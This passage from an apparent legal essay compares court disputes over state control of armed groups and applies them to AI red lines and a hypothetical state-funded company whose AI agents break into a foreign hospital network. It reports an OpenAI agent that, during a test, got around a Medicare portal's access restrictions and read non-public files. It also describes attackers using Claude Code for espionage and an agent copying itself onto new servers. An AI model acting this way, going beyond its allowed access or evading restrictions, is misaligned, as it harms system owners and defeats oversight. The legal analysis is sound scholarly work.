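The Commission's support mattered most to the International Court of Justice. In 2007 the Court could present effective control both as a test it had announced in 1986 and as part of a rule that an expert body had since codified. The ILC Articles also gave other courts a common vocabulary. When the European Court explained in 2025 why the separatists' acts were attributable to Russia, it relied on Article 4 and on complete dependence, as the International Court of Justice might have done.

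The Commission did not persuade the courts that try individuals, which kept using overall control. It has had the most influence on courts that decide the responsibility of states, but even those courts could later read Article 8 more loosely without contradicting its wording.

Agreement on the facts kept the two courts' dispute to a single legal step. The International Court of Justice relied on the tribunal's findings about Omarska and Srebrenica, so Serbia could not set one court's account of the war against the other's. Luck also played a part, because Milošević died in March 2006, before the tribunal could reach a verdict on charges that included genocide in Bosnia. As president of Serbia in 1995, he was a state organ, so if the tribunal had convicted him of the genocide at Srebrenica, the Court could not have used its test of control to avoid attributing the crime to Serbia. It would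 have had to hold Serbia responsible for genocide or reject the findings of the judges who had heard the witnesses.

Courts have agreed less about eastern Ukraine, where the European Court was surer than the Dutch judges that the DPR's Russian leaders were acting for Moscow. This difference did not matter, because overall control could be proved without resolving it. Agreement on the facts therefore helps to limit disagreement about the law but isn't essential.

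### Other duties and the absence of contradictory orders

In all three of its cases in the table, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the armed group's acts to the state but still found that the state had broken international law. This probably reduced the pressure on the Court to loosen its test, since governments that fought through others did not escape responsibility altogether. No judge has said so, and the effect is hard to prove.

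The other duty has to be one that the court can apply. Bosnia could sue only under the Genocide Convention, which happens to contain a duty to prevent. If the killings at Srebrenica had been carried out without intent to destroy a group, the Court could not have ruled against Serbia at all. A finding that a state breached the other duty can also be worth much less than attribution, since Bosnia received no compensation.

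None of the cases in the table produced contradictory orders. The Yugoslavia tribunal could not order the FRY to compensate anyone, and the International Court of Justice could not release a prisoner. Where their powers did meet, the International Court of Justice supported the tribunal by ordering Serbia, in its 2007 judgment, to hand Mladić over to it.

Some international disputes do come before more than one tribunal or procedure. When Australia and New Zealand challenged Japan's fishing for southern bluefin tuna, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered temporary measures, and an arbitral tribunal later revoked them, as Guillaume pointed out. Possible pollution from a nuclear plant at Sellafield in England came up in three procedures, under a global treaty on the sea, a regional treaty on the marine environment, and European Community law. Koskenniemi used the plant as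 the standard illustration of overlapping rules in his study for the International Law Commission.

Limits on jurisdiction did much to prevent conflicting rulings in the cases about armed groups. After the 1999 bombing of Serbia, relatives of people killed at a Belgrade broadcaster complained to the European Court while the FRY's cases against NATO states were pending at the International Court of Justice. The European Court declared the complaint inadmissible and the International Court of Justice later dismissed the FRY's cases, so no conflict arose. Georgia's dispute with Russia also produced no conflict, because Georgia's claim at the International Court of Justice had already failed when the European Court ruled on the 2008 war.

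It also helped that courts who disagree about how much control is enough rarely give a government conflicting orders, even where their powers overlap. If one court orders a state to pay for a militia's crimes and another, applying a stricter test, finds the state not responsible, the state can obey both by paying, because the second court has not forbidden payment. By contrast, if two courts award the same valley to different states, both governments hold a ruling in their favour, and neither can give way without losing the land.

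### What remained unsettled

The Yugoslavia tribunal closed at the end of 2017 without withdrawing paragraph 104, and the International Court of Justice has never responded to the cases that the Tadić judges cited as evidence of practice. Neither of the remedies Koskenniemi described has been put in place. States have not adopted a treaty rule on how much control is enough. The courts have coordinated only by using different tests for different questions, and neither the tribunal nor the International Criminal Court ever asked for an advisory opinion on the point.

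The loss of predictability that worried Koskenniemi has been moderate. A government that sponsors a militia can make a good guess about which test each court will apply, and its lawyers can advise it accordingly. Unequal treatment is the more lasting problem. Ukraine brought claims about Russian support for the same separatists to two courts, and won far more at the European Court than at the International Court of Justice. The treaties account for much of that difference, but the tests also matter, because the European Court can hold a state responsible for a local administration's acts without evidence that the state took part in them, as it did over the schools in Transdniestria.

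Few people harmed by an armed group can choose between courts, which limits the shopping for favourable courts that Guillaume feared. The FRY was not a party to the European Convention in 1995, so the families of the men killed at Srebrenica could not have sued it in the European Court of Human Rights. Their best hope of a ruling against the state was Bosnia's claim at the International Court of Justice, where the stricter tests applied. People in eastern Ukraine could sue Russia in the European Court, but only over events before Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention.

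## Which bodies would interpret an AI red line, and where they could disagree

In the cases about armed groups, the courts disagreed about rules that already bound the states concerned. Most AI red lines are not yet binding. Of the three examples in this section, only the European Union's ban on live facial recognition by police was law in late 2026. Governments had agreed on a non-binding text about weapons that choose their own targets, and the global red lines that campaigners want had no agreed text.

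### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans several uses of AI, including "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. This usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a police list. The ban has applied since February 2025, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 5*, they may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Under the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 35*), a judge or independent authority should approve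 each use beforehand unless the case is too urgent.

Each government decides whether its police may use the exceptions to the ban. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, a trade news report from just before the ban took effect, quotes a prediction that this will cause "some fragmentation" between member states. But the Act allows governments to permit less than its exceptions do, so these differences are not disagreements about what the Act means.

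National authorities interpret the ban first, with guidance from the European Commission, which published guidelines on 4 February 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is based on those guidelines. The guidelines do not bind judges. A national court that is unsure what Article 5 means can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and courts in the other member states have to follow the answer. If German and Spanish regulators disagree about how short a delay still counts as "real-time", that court can settle the question. The International Court of Justice and the Yugoslavia tribunal had no higher court to settle their disagreement.

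The European Court of Human Rights is outside this system. It applies the European Convention, which binds every EU member and countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom. *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, describes the court's ruling in Glukhin v. Russia (2023) as the first judgment on whether facial recognition is compatible with human rights.

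Nikolay Glukhin stood alone in the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist, and police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. By his account, summarised in the Human Rights Guide's *Glukhin v. Russia*, they ran screenshots through facial recognition software to identify him and collected recordings from station cameras. He said they used live facial recognition several days later to find and arrest him.

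The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. His protest had been peaceful and had endangered nobody. In a short summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), the Court called the processing of his data "particularly intrusive". According to the Ukrainian Judiciary, it found no "pressing social need" to identify him using facial recognition. The headnote to the Court's *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) adds that live facial recognition creates an even greater need for safeguards. The Court did not hold that police may never use the technology.

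The two sets of rules can treat the same search differently. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that Article 5 covers live identification but not later searches of stored material such as camera recordings. Suppose police in an EU country find a photograph of a woman who held a one-person protest in a railway station without giving notice. The next day they run the photograph through facial recognition software, identify her and fine her. A regulator applying Article 5 would find no breach, because the search was not live. The European Court of Human Rights could well find one, because the Moscow police used screenshots of Glukhin in the same way.

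But this is mostly a difference in what the two rules cover. The Act does not require police to search for protesters, and police who leave the woman alone comply with both. A real disagreement is more likely when police use one of the exceptions. Suppose a judge lets police scan the faces at a political march to find a man wanted for armed robbery, one of the listed crimes. The EU's Court of Justice might accept that the search was necessary and proportionate. The marchers could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the police had scanned thousands of people who were not suspects, and that others would stay away from the next march. Both courts would be weighing that search against the right to privacy.

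EU law makes even this disagreement less likely, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Court of Justice to protect privacy at least as well as the Convention does. The courts could still differ about what the Convention requires at a march.

### Weapons that select targets without a person

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

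The treaty's members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with the text. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. According to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the instrument, and they are to recommend its legal form in 2028.

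The text starts by describing the weapons it covers. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), describes a system that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks. On the day the group adopted its report, the chairman read his understanding of this description into the record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. A system is covered if it picks its own targets from within a class, such as enemy tanks. The position is different if the people planning the attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as one formation.

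The 2025 draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide it, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and make sure its users can anticipate its effects. States should also limit its targets, area and operating time, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, and be able to switch it off or have it disable itself. The draft set no numerical limits for these measures, so a user could comply by limiting a weapon to one square kilometre or to a hundred.

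In September 2026 the chairman changed the phrase to "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both words, but the reversed phrase attaches it only to "judgement". Delegations accepted the new wording for different reasons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Greece supports it because the surrounding text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The United Kingdom supports it because a lawful attack may need other kinds of control besides human mechanisms. Israel had objected that the old phrase could suggest continuous human supervision of the weapon while it operates.

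The same debate shows how much their readings could differ in practice. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds. The ICRC said humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly. Canada thought the measures depended on context and were not cumulative obligations, while the ICRC thought all of them were required.

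Suppose a commander launches a weapon at noon to attack vehicles of a certain kind within a set area for six hours. It hits a bus that carried soldiers that morning but is carrying civilians again. If people can exercise human judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to launch, as Israel maintains, the commander may have done enough. If someone must be able to act on new information until the strike, he has not. The ICRC would ask whether he could have anticipated and limited the effects when he launched the weapon. It also wants to avoid the problem by restricting these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the July draft for dropping this restriction and for not banning weapons aimed at people.

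No court can apply the September text as binding law. The 1980 convention does not send disputes to the International Court of Justice, so even if states adopted a binding protocol, the Court might lack jurisdiction unless the protocol granted it or the states had accepted it in some other way. The General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, as it did on nuclear weapons. The Court held in that 1996 opinion that humanitarian law covers weapons of the past, present and future, and the experts' drafts repeat that wording.

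The International Criminal Court could try the commander for attacking civilians, but it would need proof of what he knew and intended. Its member states can add weapons to its list of war crimes, and in 2017 they added blinding lasers, which a protocol to the 1980 convention already banned. The European Court of Human Rights could ask whether a state had done enough to protect lives, if the victims came within its jurisdiction.

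The legal basis of the rules therefore affects which courts can interpret them. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that humanitarian law and human rights law both apply to these weapons. At the September talks, Israel wanted the paragraph on using them in armed conflict to mention only humanitarian law, while Bangladesh and Panama wanted a wider reference. The chairman later described the result as a requirement to comply with the international law applicable in armed conflict. A human rights court could read that phrase as including human rights law, and a government that lost a case there would probably disagree.

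### Global red lines

More than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations had signed the Global Call when it was launched in September 2025, according to *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*. They want an agreement that builds on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, calls for "clear and verifiable" lines. The letter does not set the lines or name a court, although the website says the campaign's supporters want an independent organisation to implement the agreement. No such agreement had emerged by the autumn of 2026.

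IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, is more specific. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The statement makes developers responsible for showing, through testing or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines, but it does not specify who would decide whether a developer had succeeded.

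Regulators could disagree about what counts as "approval" much as the courts disagreed about "control". Suppose a company lets an AI agent rent servers and install whatever software a job needs, and the agent installs a copy of itself on a new server to finish sooner. One regulator might hold that the company approved the copy when it gave the agent general permission. Another might require approval of that particular copy. The looser reading of approval would clear the company, whereas the looser test of control makes a sponsoring state responsible.

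They could also disagree about when a breach occurs. The scientists' wording, like the chairman's reading of the weapons text, concerns what a system can do. Under that wording, a developer could cross the line if its model copied itself in a laboratory test. A regulator who thought the purpose was to stop harmful behaviour might not find a breach until a system copied itself outside the laboratory.

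### The limiting factors applied to AI

The dispute over control stayed small for several reasons, and they apply unevenly to these three rules.

| What limited the dispute over control | Live facial recognition | Autonomous weapons | Global red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts could separate the questions | Partly: a banned use and a violated right can be different things | Yes: a commander's guilt is separate from a state's responsibility | Mostly no: each body would ask whether the system crossed the line |
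| A court could disregard another's unnecessary statement | Yes, across the two European systems | Yes | Unclear until there are adjudicators |
| A codifying body supported one reading | Partly: the Commission's guidelines | No: the experts' wording allows several readings | No |
| Courts agreed on the facts | Usually, by relying on national courts | Doubtful: armies hold the evidence | Doubtful: companies hold the evidence |
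| Other duties applied | Yes: privacy and data protection | Yes: humanitarian law | Some, such as laws against hacking |
| Nobody received contradictory orders | Likely | Likely | Less likely |

Codification may help less with weapons than expected, even though governments have spent years agreeing on words. The International Law Commission could adopt a reading of Article 8 that some states disliked because its members are jurists who sit as individuals, whereas the weapons experts represent governments, any one of which could have blocked the text. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Russia told a meeting the following week that the forms of control should be left to states, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting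 Parties*. A later court could cite the text in support of several positions.

Evidence is a problem for the weapons rules too. A News article notes that public information does not always reveal how far humans were involved in a particular attack. The group's July draft required these weapons to be traceable and explainable, which would have helped investigators. But in a transcript from the day before adoption, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status as traceability. Without good records, courts would have to decide what to infer from a government's silence, and the International Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have already approached that question differently.

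Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon is used, so a state could still be held responsible for an unlawful attack even if a court took a lenient view of human control. Fewer existing laws would apply to an AI system that copied itself without stealing anything or breaking into a computer.

Contradictory orders are also more likely for the global red lines. If one country forbids a model and another allows it, a company can obey both by not releasing it. But it cannot obey both if one regulator orders it to hand over a model for inspection and another government forbids the transfer on national security grounds.

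### Where the comparison fails

No court has the authority on AI that the International Court of Justice had on state responsibility by 2007. The EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the AI Act, but US and Chinese courts do not have to follow it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on facial recognition early, in a case about one man's protest. Other courts might follow an early ruling simply because they have nothing else to cite, even if, like the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it offers little evidence for its rule.

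The courts in the control cases ruled on governments and individuals, while AI rules fall mainly on companies. Under the AI Act, a company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, which matters for a ban aimed at the police. A company may move its sales to countries whose regulators read a red line loosely. It might instead follow the strictest reading everywhere, because one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than several. Its choice will depend more on the size of the strict market than on how well that market's courts reason.

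Companies can also challenge regulators in ways that were not open to the FRY's opponents or to the families from Srebrenica. A company fined in an EU country could appeal in the national courts, which could refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. The company could later complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the fine violated its rights. Several courts might therefore interpret the same red line within a few years.

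The most serious difference is the effect of slow correction. The International Court of Justice took more than seven years to answer the Yugoslavia tribunal. Its judgment could not help the men killed at Srebrenica, but both courts were deciding who was responsible for crimes that had already happened, so a late answer could still be correct. AI red lines are supposed to operate before the harm occurs. At the launch of the Global Call, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of its organisers, said the goal was to prevent "potentially irreversible risks before they happen", according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). If a regulator wrongly decides that a dangerous model is safe to publish, and people download it, a court cannot make them all delete their copies.

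### The case for letting readings diverge

Lawyers who share Jonathan Charney's view of international courts would welcome several readings of an AI red line. The dispute over control gives them some support, because the disagreement made the law clearer. If the Yugoslavia tribunal had simply followed the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment, the Court might never have explained that classifying a war and holding a state responsible can require different tests.

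The argument also applies to AI. Nobody yet knows which measures of human control work best in combat, and Singapore's objection about air defence shows how a single rule could be wrong for some weapons. Regulators who try different rules can learn from each other's mistakes, but a poor rule in a global treaty could be hard to change, particularly if every government has a veto. Austria disagrees. In September it warned the other parties to the weapons convention that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

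Experimentation works when people can see the results, compare them and reverse the failures. Facial recognition meets these conditions fairly well. EU countries can choose whether to allow exceptions to the ban, researchers can count arrests and mistaken identifications, and a government can switch the cameras off. Wrongful arrests still harm people, but the harm does not usually spread to other countries. With weapons, the results are mostly secret, and other armies may copy a system before anyone has established how often it hits the wrong target.

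For self-replicating AI, a lenient reading of the red line in one country could expose all the others, because copies can move between servers in different countries. Regulators could still disagree about how much proof to require before a release, as long as they all enforced a common minimum. That would allow some experimentation, but governments would have to agree on the minimum first.

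## A worked example: a state-funded AI developer crosses a red line

Suppose governments did agree on a minimum, in a treaty that bars states from carrying out autonomous AI intrusions into another state's critical systems, including hospital networks. The treaty lets one state sue another at the International Court of Justice, but it has no rule on when a company's act counts as a state's act and does not require states to stop intrusions by others.

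### The facts, in four versions

A private company in one of these states, the home state, builds AI agents that look for weaknesses in computer networks. The company has its own board, 300 employees and paying customers. One Friday evening an engineer starts a group of agents on a general task. Nobody tells the agents to enter a hospital, but by midnight they are inside a hospital network in another state, the victim state. They copy staff files and disable the admissions system, so ambulances have to take patients elsewhere for two days. The engineer finds out on Sunday and stops the agents. No official in the home government knows of the intrusion until the company reports it on Monday.

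The victim state sues the home state. In every version the home government pays two thirds of the company's budget, and only the rest of its role changes:

- Funding: the government does nothing except pay.
- Planning: the government also lets the company run its agents in a state data centre, and officials meet the managers every quarter to decide which kinds of foreign network the programme will study. They have never discussed hospitals.
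- Officers: three officers from the government's military cyber command work at the company, and one of them, instead of the engineer, starts the agents on Friday.
- Order: an official asks the company to break into this hospital's network, and the company sets its agents to do it.

| Version | State organ | Complete dependence | Effective control | Overall control | Duty to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
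| Funding | No | No | No | No | No breach, because no official knew |
| Planning | No | No | No | Yes, if the test covers companies | Doubtful; officials perhaps should have known |
| Officers | Yes, through the officer | No | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Order | No | No | Yes, because the state gave instructions | Not needed; instructions are enough | Not needed |

Government funding is not enough under any test to attribute the company's conduct to the state. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, write that funding a group, giving it tools, sheltering it or tolerating its activities does not make its conduct the state's under Article 8. The company also does not depend completely on the government, because it has other customers and its board makes its own decisions. Chen, Coco and colleagues suggest that complete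 dependence might exist where a government sets up an emergency team of officials and a private security company and keeps full authority over everything the team does.

Article 5 of the ILC Articles could also apply. It covers private bodies that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If the home state had contracted the company to run its national cyber defence, whatever the company did in that role would be the state's act, even if the company broke its instructions. A research grant would not give the company that authority.

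The version with the officers is simple because a military officer is a state organ. Chen and colleagues use the example of a cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another state's power grid without permission. His state is responsible, though it would not be if he had broken in purely for private gain. The home state cannot avoid responsibility by saying it lent its officers to the company, because the rule on lent organs applies only when another state takes them over. If the officers had only trained the company's staff and the engineer had started the agents, the case would look much more like the planning version.

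The two courts agree on the order version. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, a restatement of that law by a group of experts, is consistent with their view. According to Schmitt, its editor, the manual is meant mainly for lawyers who advise governments and does not bind states. Its Rule 17 attributes a private group's cyber operation to a state when the group acts "pursuant to its instructions or under its direction or control", or when the state acknowledges and adopts the operation as its own.

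This treaty contains no duty to prevent, so the obligation here is weaker than Serbia's was. The victim state would have to rely on the general duty of care in Rule 6 of the manual, under which a state must not allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Jensen (2017) explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a review of the manual, that the duty begins only when the state knows or should have known of the harm, and that it does not require the state to monitor networks. Governments have been less willing than the experts to accept this duty, and in a UN group they agreed only that states "should" take such care.

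If the victim state had warned the home government on Saturday morning and officials had waited until Monday to call the company, the home state would have breached this duty even in the funding version. The victim state would also have a better claim to compensation than Bosnia had, because it could show that a call on Saturday would have reopened admissions a day earlier.

### Where effective and overall control disagree

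In the planning version, the home state has financed and equipped the company and helped to plan its programme. The intrusion is therefore the home state's act under the overall control test, and would still be if officials had told the managers to keep the agents away from hospitals. Under the effective control test it is not the state's act, because no official chose the hospital, started the agents or knew where they had gone.

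The victim state might argue that officials could have switched off the data centre at any time. CCDCOE's *Attribution*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, gives this argument some support by describing effective control as the state being "able to control" how an operation begins, proceeds and ends. But the International Court of Justice has looked for control that a state actually exercised, and if the power to cut the electricity were enough, a government would be answerable for every customer of its data centres. The location of the servers is also weak evidence. The Tallinn experts thought that launching an operation from government infrastructure was usually not enough to show that the government was behind it, since intruders can take over or imitate such infrastructure.

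A better argument relies on the word "direction" in Article 8. Most lawyers treat direction and control as one standard, but Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. On this view, a state directs a group if it leads the group over a period of time without giving express orders. Officials who choose the programme's subjects every quarter come fairly close to that. They had not put foreign hospitals on the list, but if they had, the victim state would have a strong case.

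Jensen reads the effective control test more strictly than this. He thinks a state could supply the tools, identify the targets and choose the date without becoming responsible, and he notes that some people allege Russia did this when hackers attacked Estonia in 2007. He bases this view on the 1986 judgment, in which the court held that helping to select the contras' targets and plan their operations did not amount to effective control. His reading seems too strict for cyber operations, where little may be left to decide once the state has chosen the target and the date. The Tallinn experts' example of effective control is a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its targets.

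Most governments that have taken a position would side with the International Court of Justice. CCDCOE lists Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway as supporters of effective control in cyber cases, and Ireland has cited the Court's test too. Brazil adds that the difficulty of tracing cyber operations is no reason to lower the standard. Chen and colleagues accept that overall control may suit cyberspace better, because states tend to keep their links with hackers informal and deniable. They think it could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states adopted it, but that it is too early to say this has happened. The victim state would therefore probably lose its case in the planning version of the example.

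The disagreement also matters before anyone goes to court. A state may respond to another state's breach with countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful), but it may not take them against a private company whose conduct is not attributable to a state. A victim state that applied overall control might think it could lawfully disable the government data centre. If the Court later applied effective control and found no other breach by the home state, the victim state would itself have broken the law. According to CCDCOE, a state that takes countermeasures after blaming the wrong state is responsible even if it weighed the evidence reasonably.

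### Companies and software agents as groups

The Tadić Appeals Chamber reserved overall control for an "organised and hierarchically structured group". A company is more hierarchical than many militias, with managers, written rules and the power to dismiss employees who ignore them. But the Chamber was writing about armed groups and their military activity. Its reasoning that members normally do what their leaders expect also applies to employees, so a court that accepted overall control for state responsibility could sensibly extend it to a company that breaks into networks. That extension does not follow from the cases the Chamber cited, however, and the International Court of Justice would probably object that it stretches state responsibility even further than Tadić did.

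If the agents belonged to a loose collective of volunteers who shared code online, the collective would have no such structure, and the planning version would fail even under Tadić.

The agents themselves are not a "group of persons" under Article 8, however well they coordinate, because software is not a person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a paper on agency law, reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be legal agents under the common law. Agents are also hard to count, since one company can run many copies of the same model, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats identifying an individual AI as a separate legal problem. Just Security warns that agents which seem to operate in isolation could together complete a ransomware campaign without human intervention. A court that looked for a hierarchy among such agents might find none and miss the person behind them. It would do better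 to ask who deployed the agents and apply the tests to that person or company.

### Control over the developer and control over its system

Here "control" can describe the state's relationship with the company or the company's relationship with its AI agents. The effective control and overall control tests concern only the first. In the hypothetical, the company failed to control its agents, which entered a hospital nobody had chosen as a target. If attribution required control in both relationships, nobody would be responsible for what a badly supervised system did, and a ban on autonomous intrusions would fail in the cases it was written for.

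Private law has a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that if liability depends on how much control an operator has over its AI agent, an operator can avoid liability by not controlling the agent. UN model rules on automated contracts instead deal with attributing a system's actions to the people who use it.

Some lawyers doubt that states can be held responsible for very autonomous systems at all. A post on Verfassungsblog (2024) summarises the scholar Jaemin Lee's argument that future systems may become so independent of human control that it would be problematic to blame an owner who did not know what they were doing. The post itself argues that the existing rules of attribution can cope. This is convincing for a state's own organs, because an army that launches an AI system has acted, whatever the system does next. For a private developer, a court would still have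 to decide how closely the state was involved with the company. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that workshop participants disagreed about how much AI changes, but it concludes that the existing legal regimes still apply.

International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) proposes a larger change, in which courts would rely on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability instead of reconstructing what decision-makers intended. Foreseeability is a sensible test of whether a state did enough to prevent harm, but it works less well as a rule of attribution, because a government that pays for AI research can usually foresee that somebody will misuse the results.

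Autonomy also complicates the version in which the official gives an order. Suppose the official asked the company to enter only the victim state's health ministry, and the agents moved on to the hospital by themselves. Chen and colleagues and Jensen both say that a private group's conduct beyond its instructions is not attributable to the state. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, such conduct may still be attributable if it was incidental to the mission. A court could reasonably find that it was, because someone who sends autonomous agents into a network accepts that they will find their own route. Germany's published position supports this, since it requires control over a specific operation or set of operations, but not influence over every technical detail.

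### The Medicare portal

The closest real case to the hypothetical happened in Australia, though it involved no government funding. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test of the company's models. The portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some of the information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got around the restrictions, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server.

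OpenAI found the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

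Both OpenAI and the Australian government describe a test that OpenAI ran for its own purposes, and neither has publicly claimed that the US government took part. On those facts, the intrusion is not attributable to the United States under any legal test. To show effective control, Australia would need evidence that American officials ordered or controlled OpenAI's test. To show overall control, it would need evidence that they financed or equipped OpenAI's cyber work and helped to plan it. To show that the United States failed in its duty of care, Australia would need proof that American officials knew, or should have known, in time to act. That claim might still fail because the consequences were not serious.

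A government can have the power to regulate a company without controlling what its systems do. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a US export-control directive that made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled the models for all customers. A government that can do this has great influence over a developer, so if it knew of a danger, that knowledge might be relevant to a duty to prevent harm. But it has not thereby chosen the developer's targets or helped plan its operations.

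### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against roughly thirty targets worldwide and succeeded against some of them. According to the Lieber Institute, the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers took large amounts of private data with little human supervision.

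Anthropic's position differed from OpenAI's in the Medicare case because outsiders were running its system against its wishes. The attackers' relationship with China is therefore what matters, rather than Anthropic's with its own government. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, but the workshop report called the group only "allegedly" state-sponsored.

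"State-sponsored" does not correspond to any of the legal tests. If the members were intelligence officers acting officially, their conduct would be attributable to China without any test of control. If they were contractors, effective control would require evidence that officials had chosen these targets or controlled this campaign. Overall control would require proof that officials supported the group and helped plan its activity, and that the group was organised enough for the test to apply. A private company's assessment of who carried out the campaign can be a starting point for this evidence, but Chen and colleagues distinguish such technical attribution from legal attribution.

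Attribution alone might not have established a violation either. The Tallinn experts thought that peacetime espionage by a state does not in itself break international law, although the way the state carries it out might. The imagined treaty would change that for critical systems, so the choice between the tests of control would matter more.

### What the treaty could specify

Treaty drafters can settle most of these doubts by agreeing on a clear special rule of attribution, which the Genocide Convention lacked. Clauses such as these would answer the questions in the hypothetical:

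- "A state is responsible for an intrusion by any company or other organised body that it finances or equips, if it also helps to plan that body's cyber operations." Drafters who preferred effective control could write instead that the state must have ordered or controlled the intrusion itself.
- "The actions of an AI system are the actions of whoever deployed it, whether or not anyone intended them."
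- "A state that orders an intrusion is responsible for everything the system does in carrying it out, including what the state did not foresee."
- "Each state shall require developers to record who set an agent's task and who approved its actions, and to report an intrusion within three days of discovering it."
- "A court may draw conclusions from a state's refusal to produce these records."

The choice in the opening clause is the hardest because each option gives governments a bad incentive. Under effective control, officials are safest if they fund a cyber programme and ask no questions about its targets. Under overall control, they risk more by joining a planning meeting, even if they join only to keep the agents away from hospitals, so a government that wanted to supervise a dangerous developer might stay away. Drafters could exempt supervision meant only to reduce danger, but a state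 secretly helping to choose targets would claim the exemption too, so courts would need the records to tell the two apart.

Governments that subsidise their AI industries would probably accept record-keeping and reporting duties more readily than the broader rule on attribution. Those duties do not require a victim to prove a secret relationship, and they can help before the damage spreads. In the Medicare case, Australia would have heard by 14 August under a three-day reporting deadline.
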